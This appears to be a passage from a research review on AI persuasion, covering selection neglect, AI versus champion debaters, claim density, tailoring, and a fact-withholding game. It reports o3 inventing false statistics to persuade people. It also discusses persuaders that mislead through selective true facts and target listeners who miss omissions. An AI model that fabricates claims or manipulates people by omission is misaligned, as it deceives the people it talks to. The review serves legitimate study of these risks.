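Listeners can sometimes infer that a speaker has no better argument to offer. If a job reference praises only a candidate's handwriting, the reader will suspect that the candidate has few other merits. Samuel Barnett, Thomas Griffiths and Robert Hawkins studied this in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (2022), using a game in which a speaker sees a set of sticks and shows one to a judge. The judge decides whether the sticks' average length is above or below a midpoint, and the speaker wants a particular answer.

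Suppose that there are five sticks, that every length from one to nine inches is equally likely, and that the speaker wants the judge to think the average is above five inches. The speaker shows a six-inch stick. If the speaker picked it at random, the other four should average five inches, and the best estimate for all five is 5.2. But if the speaker picked the longest stick, the other four are all shorter than six inches and should average 3.5. The best estimate is then

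(6 + 4 × 3.5) / 5 = 4

The six-inch stick has become evidence against the speaker's claim. On these assumptions, any stick shorter than about 7.7 inches would backfire.

Barnett and colleagues found that weak evidence backfired only among participants who expected speakers to choose the strongest evidence they had. Participants without that expectation treated the same stick as mild support. The experiment shows that some people allow for selection without any hint, at least in a game where they know that the speaker wants to win and can easily imagine a better stick.

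Weak evidence can also backfire for a reason unrelated to vigilance. Brown University (2011) described experiments by Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman in which people judged a prediction less likely after reading a weak reason to believe it. In one example, the reason for expecting hybrid and electric cars to spread was a tax credit of only $250, and nobody was trying to win an argument. The researchers thought that people focused on the tax credit and forgot the other reasons why such cars might spread, which would make the backfire itself a case of neglecting what isn't in view. Barnett and colleagues' result is better evidence of vigilance because it depended on what participants expected of the speaker.

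Even vigilance of this kind protects people better against clumsy persuaders than against skilful ones. The judge grows suspicious because the stick is short, so a speaker who has an eight-inch stick will show that instead. This vigilance would hinder a predictor only if all its arguments were weak.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Laboratory participants see a selective source for perhaps an hour, while regular viewers of a partisan news channel have years to discover what it leaves out. In September 2020, shortly before the American presidential election, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel. They offered about 300 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch its rival CNN for up to seven hours a week for a month, and used quizzes to check that they watched. The two channels covered different topics, with CNN covering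 the government's failures in handling Covid-19 much more, for example, and Fox covering violent protests more.

If Fox viewers had already allowed for what their channel left out, learning some of it from CNN should have changed their beliefs very little. But the viewers whom researchers paid to watch CNN became about 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that many other countries had controlled the virus better than the United States. They were also about 13 points less likely to think that activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won. These figures are differences in the share of people who agreed, so they don't show how far any one person's beliefs moved. The viewers also became less confident that Fox would report it if President Trump did something wrong.

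This last result resembles the experiment with the toys, because the viewers began to doubt their usual source after another source gave them something to compare it with, which years of watching Fox had not done. The viewers were also committed partisans, whose stubbornness should make them the hardest people to steer. A month of hearing about different events seems to have had more effect on them than campaign contact, which Broockman and Kalla had earlier found to have no effect on average in general elections.

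The experiment can't isolate the effect of selection. CNN also selects its stories, and its presenters interpret events as well as report them, so some of the change may have come from the commentary. The change also took many hours of paid viewing, and most of it had faded two months later, when participants had largely gone back to their old viewing habits. Perhaps Fox's selection had moved them back, or perhaps they had forgotten what they learned. Either way, they didn't keep correcting for what Fox left out.

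### Why people sometimes notice

Knowing a speaker's motive does not always keep people from being misled. In the stick game, people discounted weak evidence if they expected the speaker to pick the best available. But the land sellers were misled even though they knew the buyer wanted a low price, and so were the students given one side of a lawsuit, who knew that the arguments came from one party. Listeners who know a speaker's motive can tell which way the speaker will lean, but they also have to remember the motive while they weigh the evidence.

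Listeners account for selection better when they know what else the speaker could have said. The children had seen the toy's other functions, and anyone in the stick game could picture a longer stick. Such knowledge doesn't always help, since many of Enke's participants never tried to work out what the missing numbers should average, though they could have. Without it, even a suspicious listener can only guess how much to discount what they hear.

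The evidence on feedback is mixed. Jin and colleagues found that people were not sceptical enough without repeated feedback, but Enke found no improvement even after participants had completed six rounds and learned the correct answers. The results may differ because some feedback reveals the mistake more clearly. A receiver who guesses 3 after a silence and then learns that the number was 1 can easily see what went wrong. In Enke's task, even a perfect reasoner's estimate was often slightly off because of chance, so an error gave participants less reason to suspect their method. In an earlier version of Enke's experiment, participants also rarely changed their estimates after seeing that others with the same information had reached different ones.

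Extra effort seems to do little unless people direct it at what is missing. Enke's participants did slightly better when they spent more time on a problem, but the relationship was weak. They spent 48 seconds on average, and would have needed about four more minutes to go from ignoring the selection completely to correcting for it fully. Rating the other side's case or reading a one-line hint took much less time and helped far more.

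### What a person talking to an AI would have

If a label told the pension client that a pension company had paid for an AI system's advice, she would know which way the advice was likely to lean. That would help, but the lawsuit experiments suggest that she would still not correct for it enough, especially if the case she heard was coherent and the other side also had a good case.

She would be even less likely to know what the AI could have said. Jin and colleagues' game had five possible numbers, whereas hundreds of facts might bear on her pension. People often turn to an AI system because they don't know a subject, so they can't tell whether its answer is complete. She could ask it what it had left out. A truthful predictor could then palter, as the buyers did, but she would have its reply in writing and could check whether it had answered her question. She could also put the same question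 to an assistant with no stake in the decision, which might tell her what the first had left out, as CNN did for the Fox viewers.

Clear feedback would usually come too late. She might not discover for 20 years that she had needed the guaranteed income, and even then she might blame the markets for her losses. People get quicker feedback on smaller choices, such as restaurants and recipes, but an AI that answered fully about those could still be selective about her pension.

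People can read an AI persuader's replies as slowly as they like, which is harder to do with a salesman's pitch in a meeting. But AI persuaders tend to write long replies full of facts, and a reader who is busy following them may have little attention left for what they omit. Enke's experiment with awkward numbers suggests this, although its participants weren't reading arguments. A predictor might also be able to identify people who don't correct for missing information and save its most selective pitches for them.

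The most effective protection in these experiments was also the easiest to use. An AI system could end each piece of advice by asking the client how strong she thinks the case against that advice is. A persuader would have no reason to ask this, so the question would have to come from a regulator, the interface's designer, or the client herself.

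## How far AI persuaders have moved people

Laboratory games show that people often fail to allow for selection, but they don't show how far an AI could move someone in an ordinary argument. Two large British projects have measured that. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI systems against some of the best human persuaders they could find. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, examined what makes one AI system more persuasive than another.

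### AI systems against champion debaters

In the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without knowing whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The human persuaders included debaters from world championships, professional canvassers, ordinary members of the public, and the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance, practised for about an hour and a half and could win bonuses of £1,000. The 19 canvassers who argued about policy got the issues a week ahead and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

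In the experiments with debaters, the AI systems moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points and the debaters by 8.3. The canvassers, in a separate experiment, moved them by 6.9. The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. Coaching raised their effect to 9.7 points, still about four points short of the AI. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

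Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, producing 318 estimates, and found no individual who exceeded the AI average. These estimates are rough because a typical debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. But people within the same group seem to have differed little in skill, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If so, even a debater three standard deviations above the average would have moved people by only about 10.4 points.

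The humans' approach made little difference either. They reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or sympathetic listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and the AI outperformed them by six points.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

The AI wrote far more than the humans and did so far faster. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some AI systems to the debaters' typical message length and reply time. These systems averaged 55 words per message and took about a minute and a half to reply. They scored 4.2 points below the unrestricted AI and the coached debaters scored 4.1 points below it, so the two were effectively tied.

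The restriction also cut the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Consistent with this, participants' ratings of how strong their partner's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while their ratings of how well their partner understood them fell by only about seven.

Claim density, the number of such claims in a conversation, accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Counting only the accurate claims lowered this to 75%. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for claim density, the remaining difference in persuasive effect between AI and humans was small and not statistically significant.

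Selection neglect would produce this pattern, since listeners who allowed for how easily the AI can find favourable claims would learn little from the thirty-seventh one. But ordinary learning could also produce it, because most people know few facts about most policies and may have learned something useful from the claims. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open why more claims persuade more, but they suggest three possibilities. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. If people need to hear one particular argument, a predictor could go straight to it and persuade them with a few sentences, but if every claim adds a little, it would still have to get people to read a great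 deal.

### Many claims or the right ones

Experiments on conspiracy theories help separate these possibilities. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had an AI argue against it. In the standard version, average belief fell by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it told more stories and appealed more to feelings, but belief fell by only 3.8 points.

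When the AI was asked to be brief, its messages were half as long and contained about a third fewer claims, but belief still fell by 13.8 points, which was not significantly different from the standard version. Costello and colleagues think the effect may depend on giving the right counterevidence rather than on the amount. In a second experiment, a single message about the person's own theory had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

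This contradicts the finding on claim density less than it seems to. In the comparison between restricted and unrestricted AI, persuasion rose by about 2.6 points each time the number of claims doubled. At that rate, cutting claims by a third would reduce persuasion by only about 1.5 points. The experiment by Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, so it could have missed a loss that small.

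In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven AI models on 19,145 Americans. They compared a simple instruction to persuade with an instruction to persuade using information. The information instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT-5 much less persuasive. GPT-5 increased the share of people who took its side by 20 percentage points with the simple instruction, but by only 11 with the information instruction. Conversations with more named sources and figures were also no more persuasive than others. Supplying more information therefore doesn't reliably make every model more persuasive, even though removing the facts altogether weakens persuasion a great deal.

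### What made some AI systems more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested the possible causes on a larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions. They then checked 466,769 of the models' claims with an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals.

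OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by about nine points in conversation, compared with 6.1 points with a 200-word message. Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart in how far they moved people.

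The researchers also trained some models specifically to persuade. One method, imitating 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, made almost no difference. The other used a reward model, a second AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

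A reward model is a crude predictor that forecasts reactions and searches for the best reply. It added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of openly available models, enough to make a small model that could run on a laptop as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. For the leading commercial models, it added only about 0.6 points to a 9.8-point effect. The researchers suspect these models wrote 12 very similar replies, which left the reward model little to choose from. They also think a system that could choose between whole strategies would do better.

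Telling the model to provide facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight instructions, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use the listening techniques of skilled canvassers, were less effective than the simple instruction.

Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

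| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Reward model, on openly available models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
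| Telling the model to make things up | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The last row suggests that false claims were a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Across all the conditions, false claims added nothing to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of true ones it can recall correctly.

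When the researchers combined the most effective model, training and instructions, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate.

### Listeners rarely noticed false claims

Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were hardly more suspicious of AI partners that told them more falsehoods, which suggests that their checks on what the AI told them did not work well. The correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion, and participants felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones.

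Few people have any idea how much a policy would cost or how it worked in Denmark, so they find a wrong figure as plausible as the right one. The participants might have caught more errors in ordinary life, where they could look things up or ask a friend. But if they couldn't spot false claims during the conversation, they had even less chance of spotting true claims chosen to mislead them.

### From opinions to actions

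In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people to act, comparing it with canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could donate from a £1 bonus. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did gave larger amounts.

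Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether an AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, conversations of about seven minutes increased the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

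Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much the AI changed opinions and how much it increased signing, either across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment or across eight strategies in the second. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI combine all the others, which included helping people plan what to do and asking for small commitments first.

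The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but gained signatures mainly from people who already had. Much of its influence on behaviour therefore consisted of getting sympathetic people to do something easy. That could still decide a close election, but it does little to test people's vigilance, because they already agree.

All these actions were also low-stakes, so the experiments can't show how well people check what they hear when a mistake would seriously hurt them.

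### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments, a median of ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This left the AI 1.5 points ahead. Participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

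*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after one month. The studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

Some changes last longer. Costello and colleagues report that in their earlier work, the fall in conspiracy beliefs was about as large two months later. This may be because someone who learns why the flag on the Moon seemed to wave has a lasting answer to that piece of evidence, whereas an opinion about taxes depends on many considerations, and people keep hearing new ones from the news and friends.

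The fading fits both views of the predictor. It may mean that people return to opinions that rest on everything else they know, as the case for vigilance would suggest. But a single conversation is a poor test of a persuader that can talk to someone repeatedly. And if the pension client signs on the day of the meeting, she can't reverse the transfer when the adviser's arguments later lose their force.

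### Whether persuasiveness is levelling off

If vigilance sets a low limit on persuasion, models should eventually stop becoming more persuasive as they improve. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that persuasion was still rising with model size, but slowly, by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, doubling an effect of 10.6 points through size alone would take nearly five million times as much computing power. Among models that companies had already trained heavily for conversation, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasion. The large gains came from changes in training and instructions, which are harder to forecast.

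Evidence from newer models is mixed:

- Hackenburg and colleagues mostly used newer models with the same instruction to provide facts, and their 13.9 points lies between the 10.6 that this instruction achieved in the earlier study and the 15.9 of its best combination. The issues differed, so these figures can't show a trend.
- Chen and colleagues tested four models in August 2025 and four in November, when newer models replaced all of them except Grok 4. In both experiments, the models shifted the share of people on their side of the minimum wage question by about 14 percentage points. In the second experiment, though, the AI always argued against the participant's existing opinion, which it didn't in the first.
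- Costello and colleagues used GPT-4 in their first experiment and GPT-5.2 in their second, and the average fall in conspiracy beliefs grew from 10.9 points to 14.6. They recruited the two groups differently, so the model may not explain the whole increase.

Models seem to be making more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) counted 2.9 times as many claims per message as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, using the same persuasion instruction and some of the same issues. The newer model is the most likely reason, though the study did not compare models directly.

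Reading speed limits this way of becoming more persuasive. Six AI replies of 294 words come to almost 1,800 words, or about seven minutes of reading in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. If persuasion rises by 2.6 points each time the number of claims doubles, the next gain of that size would require 74 claims, and the one after that 148. An AI could write them in seconds, but few people would read them. This limit would come from attention rather than vigilance, and it would apply only to persuaders that rely on making many claims.

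None of these studies shows a plateau, and none shows persuasiveness rising as quickly as AI's abilities in mathematics or programming. They all tested some version of a short written argument with a stranger. Even if AI stops improving at that, an AI that knew its listener better or had more time might still be more persuasive.

### What the results mean for the ceiling

The experiments rule out a ceiling on persuasion at the level of gifted humans. Mercier expected AI persuasion to level off not far above the most persuasive people, but the AI systems moved attitudes about two-thirds further than champion debaters did. The debaters' audiences could have moved further, since they did so for an AI that supplied more claims in the same time. The debaters were limited by how quickly they could think and type, so their modest results are weak evidence of how well listeners resist persuasion.

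Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had earlier found that campaign contact had no average effect on votes in general elections. In newer experiments by Chen and colleagues, who include Kalla, AI conversations increased the share of people who took the AI's side on immigration by 20 percentage points, while a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds increased it by 13.5. These were immediate changes of opinion about a policy, which are much easier to produce than a change of vote weeks later, but they show that people's opinions can shift a good deal when someone has their attention.

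There is also little sign that AI's influence is unlimited. When the AI had no more words or time than the coached debaters, it was no more persuasive, so it had apparently not discovered any phrases or psychological tricks that humans lack. More than half of the people who initially opposed a proposal still didn't support it after talking to an unrestricted AI. Even the 26-point shift estimated among opponents in the earlier study would only move someone from 20 on the scale to 46, which is still slightly against.

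Participants may also have been easier to persuade because they couldn't judge the source, though some evidence suggests this mattered little. When Costello and colleagues told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points, not significantly less than in the standard version. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, however, found that disclosing persuasive intent does reduce persuasion. Both results are consistent with a modest reduction, because the conspiracy theory experiment was too small to detect one.

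### Outside paid experiments

The AI's advantage depended heavily on the conversations being typed. The debaters produced 54 words in about 95 seconds, or 34 words a minute, while people speak at around 150. In a spoken conversation, a debater could make several times as many claims, and an AI with a voice would need two minutes to say what it can write in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues also stopped the humans from pasting in prepared text, which a real campaigner could do. The human persuaders were also strangers, and a doctor or a friend might do better.

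Participants received about £12 an hour, and few people would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot without pay. But pay doesn't entirely explain how long they stayed, because participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, and they stayed for seven on average.

Some writers doubt that these abilities have had much effect in the world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use such systems, so if they were superhuman persuaders we should see the effects, and we don't. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks AI probably doesn't out-persuade professionals outside the laboratory. Linch counts building relationships, capturing attention and changing what a whole society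 takes for granted as forms of persuasion, and experiments with short conversations test none of these.

The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence that listeners are hard to persuade than it seems. Suppose a campaign got one voter in 20 to talk to an AI for 15 minutes, and the effect faded to 1.9 points by election day. Average opinion across the electorate would have moved by about a tenth of a point, which nobody would notice. An AI could be very persuasive and still have no visible effect on national politics if it reached few people, and only once each.

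Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also sees reach as the main obstacle, at least in the sense that turning persuasive ability into influence may be harder than acquiring it. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Paltering does both, since it deceives people with true reasons they can inspect.

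## Whether predicting the individual makes persuasion stronger

AI systems have beaten champion debaters mainly by making more claims, and predicting how the particular reader would respond has helped little. The argument that a predictor could convince people of nearly anything depends on such predictions. If knowing a person well makes persuasion much stronger, current results understate what a truthful persuader could do.

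### Tests of tailoring

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gives the most precise estimate of how much personal information adds to persuasion. The researchers tried three methods. In the simplest, they told the AI how the participant had rated the issue and why. They also trained models on conversations that included these answers and nine other details, such as age, gender and party. Finally, they gave all this information to a reward model, which picked the reply it predicted would persuade that participant most. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

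In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents basic personal information about the participant they were debating. The odds of greater agreement were 81% higher when GPT-4 had this information than when a human opponent did not. This difference combines the effect of having the information with the effect of being an AI.

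The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), also reports that GPT-4 without personal information raised the odds by 21% and that humans with the information lowered them by 17%, though neither result was statistically significant. Dividing 1.82 by 1.21 suggests that the information raised GPT-4's odds by about 50%. The groups were small, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 100%.

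Earlier studies of microtargeting, which means sending people different messages based on their data, had conflicting results in the same way. Sandra Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT's messages influenced readers more when they matched the reader's personality or politics. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, also in 2024, found no benefit from tailoring.

Some apparent successes come from studies without a proper comparison. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots tailored their arguments to people's political preferences. When Lin and colleagues reviewed the conversations, personalisation seemed to be the most effective strategy. They then ran a fourth experiment with a control group that got untailored answers, and found no significant difference between the groups.

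The conversations that Chen and colleagues collected could mislead in the same way. People changed their opinions more when the AI had asked about them or tailored its messages, but opinion change was more than four times as strongly associated with calls to action. An AI probably calls for action once someone is already agreeing. Similarly, people who talk openly about themselves may be easier to persuade, whatever the AI does with the information.

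### Richer information about the person

We can infer little about how someone thinks from their age and party, so researchers have begun to give AI systems more information about each person. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI had a summary of a long survey about the person's personality, hobbies and life events. Another had summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and a third had no personal information.

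Participants noticed the tailoring, but after the first day they were less inclined to take advice from either personalised version than from the plain one. The version with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so its instructions to personalise probably put people off. The survey version later closed much of the gap with the plain one. The AI wasn't arguing for a particular conclusion, so these results concern people's openness to advice more than persuasion.

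Yazan and colleagues tested persuasion by giving 407 people a fictional decision about whether to approve a risk budget for a flood barrier. Participants read a recommendation from experts, then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4 that argued against it. Some assistants explained their points with analogies from the participant's work or hobbies, and some used a warm tone. The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Personal analogies or warmth alone reduced the effect, but using both together restored it.

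All the assistants used the same arguments, so the experiment tested only different ways of presenting them. The pension adviser would gain little by explaining transfers in terms of his client's favourite hobby, but far more by learning that she didn't know a transfer was irreversible, because he could then not mention it.

A persuader that misjudges its audience can also lose the benefit of tailoring. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. GPT-4.5 and human writers tailored posts to 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Tailoring helped in one of the two experiments. In the other, posts aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse.

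The largest effect comes from the smallest study, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. When the chatbot received these readings, people moved 0.57 points further towards its position on a seven-point scale than when it did not, or almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. They moved towards its position in 53% of the conversations where it received the readings and 26% of the others.

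With so few participants, the true effect could be close to zero. The chatbot also received extra instructions with the readings to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. It asked fewer questions in these conversations, and a chatbot that asserted more might have done as well without any readings.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compared. An AI without a profile still learns about people during a conversation, because they tell it what they think and where they disagree. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Some of that gain may have come from answering each person's objections. A profile can add only what the conversation doesn't reveal, so knowing the listener could still help persuasion even when a profile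 adds little.

The experiments also differed in what they tailored. Tailoring analogies or tone changes how an argument sounds, while tailoring to a person's reasons and values can change which argument an AI uses. A truthful predictor would also need information about which facts the person already knows, and hardly any of these experiments provided it.

### A game of choosing what to reveal

The closest laboratory model of truthful selection is a game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The game tests whether a persuader can plan how to change someone's choice by using theory of mind, the ability to understand people's behaviour through what they believe and want.

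A target has to choose among three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things that the target may like, dislike or not care about, so there are nine facts about the proposals' effects. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five. The persuader wants the target to choose a particular proposal and can reveal any number of the other four facts.

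Suppose the proposals concern AI policy, and the target likes safety, fast development and public trust equally. A proposal gains a point for each of these that it raises and loses a point for each that it lowers. The target counts an unknown effect as zero. The following numbers fit the rules of the game:

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at first | Score after two chosen facts | Score with all facts |
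|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (unknown) | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (unknown) | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target initially prefers C, and the persuader wants A. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, the target switches to A. Either fact alone would produce a tie. If the persuader reveals everything, the target chooses B, which is the best option. The persuader can therefore get the target to choose A only by revealing some facts and withholding others.

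A persuader would rarely win by luck. If it revealed six facts at random, with repeats allowed, it would avoid both unwelcome facts about B 22% of the time. It would reveal both useful facts in 34% of those cases, so it would win about 7.5% of games.

In one condition, the game showed the persuader what the target knew and valued. In the other, it hid this information and the persuader had to ask. Moore and colleagues tested human persuaders and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, against three kinds of target:

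- The first was a bot that always chose the highest-scoring proposal. It answered questions honestly but volunteered nothing, and when proposals tied it kept its earlier choice.
- The second was a person playing a role, whom the researchers told what to value and paid for choosing well.
- The third was a person choosing by their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

The table gives the share of games in which the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal:

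| Target | o3, target's mind shown | o3, target's mind hidden | Humans, target's mind shown | Humans, target's mind hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People playing a role | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

### What knowing the target was worth

o3 persuaded the bot more than ten times as often when it was told what the bot knew and wanted. This is the strongest evidence here that predicting the individual makes persuasion stronger, because o3 could persuade the bot only by choosing the right facts. Human persuaders did no better with the same information, perhaps because they found it hard to keep track of so many facts and preferences.

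When the bot's mind was hidden, o3 asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed more facts, 5.3 per game against 2.5. That made it more likely to reveal something in favour of B. It was good at working out which facts would move a target when it had information about that target, but bad at getting the information itself.

With people, o3 did much better in the hidden condition, although it asked fewer than one question per game. People often told it what they wanted without being asked. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant when people played a role. It was large when they used their own values, but the 94% comes from only 18 games. Moore and colleagues had left out most games in that experiment because the targets' first choices didn't match their survey answers. When they included those games, the difference was no longer significant.

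Moore and colleagues also calculated what the bot would have chosen after each conversation with a person. In the role-playing games, when the target's mental state was hidden from o3, it persuaded 51% of people, but the facts it revealed would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. When o3 was shown the target's mental state, the figures were 66% and 17%. Most of o3's success with people therefore came from something other than selecting the right facts.

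Some of the difference came from ties, where people may choose the proposal the persuader wants but the bot never does. In other games, o3 tried to change what people valued, for example by arguing that tight safety controls can hide problems. The role-players never chose a worse proposal than the bot would have, and in 19% of games they chose a better one.

### Whether the persuaders lied

The game prevented persuaders from giving the bot false information, according to *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). That earlier paper also supplied the results for human persuaders against the bot. When the targets were people, however, the transcripts show o3 inventing details. The game specified only whether a proposal would raise or lower something, but o3 told one person that a proposal's turbines would increase local biodiversity by more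 than 20%, and another that a wider school menu would waste 15% to 20% of the food.

The success rates combine games won with made-up claims and games won with true statements. Only the games against the bot isolate the effect of truthful selection, and the bot is an unusually naive listener. It doesn't account for why the persuader mentioned one fact and left out another, so the game assumes selection neglect.

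The version of o3 in the experiments dates from April 2025, and OpenAI has since released several stronger generations of models. o3's failure to ask questions may be a weakness that developers can easily fix. In the 2025 paper, an older model, o1-preview, won about 20% of games with hidden minds under the usual rules, but it won 80% in a small test where it had to choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact.

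### Forecasting one person's reaction

A persuader outside the laboratory never sees a list of what someone knows and values, so it has to predict their reactions from whatever it can learn. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models do this, using data from 301 young smokers who had each rated ten messages about quitting. The models received seven of each person's ratings, along with details such as age and smoking habits, and predicted the other three.

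The best models predicted the exact rating on a five-point scale 45% to 49% of the time, depending on the question. When the researchers merged the ratings into negative, neutral and positive, accuracy rose to between 66% and 75%. Without the person's earlier ratings, no model got more than 39% exactly right. Models given only the personal details did little better than chance, after allowing for how common each rating was. This may help explain why tailoring to demographic details has achieved so little.

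These models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Their task was also easier than predicting whether a message will change behavior, because a smoker can rate a message as very helpful and still smoke as much as before.

Forecasting average reactions is a different problem from forecasting individual ones. Individual quirks partly cancel out across a crowd, so a model can predict the average correctly and still be wrong about nearly everyone. Suppose two arguments each move people by 10 points on average. Everyone might respond equally to both, or half might move 20 points after the first and not at all after the second, while the other half do the reverse. A persuader who knows only the averages will move people by an average of 10 points in either case. In the second case, a persuader who always knows which argument suits each person will move them by 20, and one who is right 60%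 of the time will move them by an average of 12.

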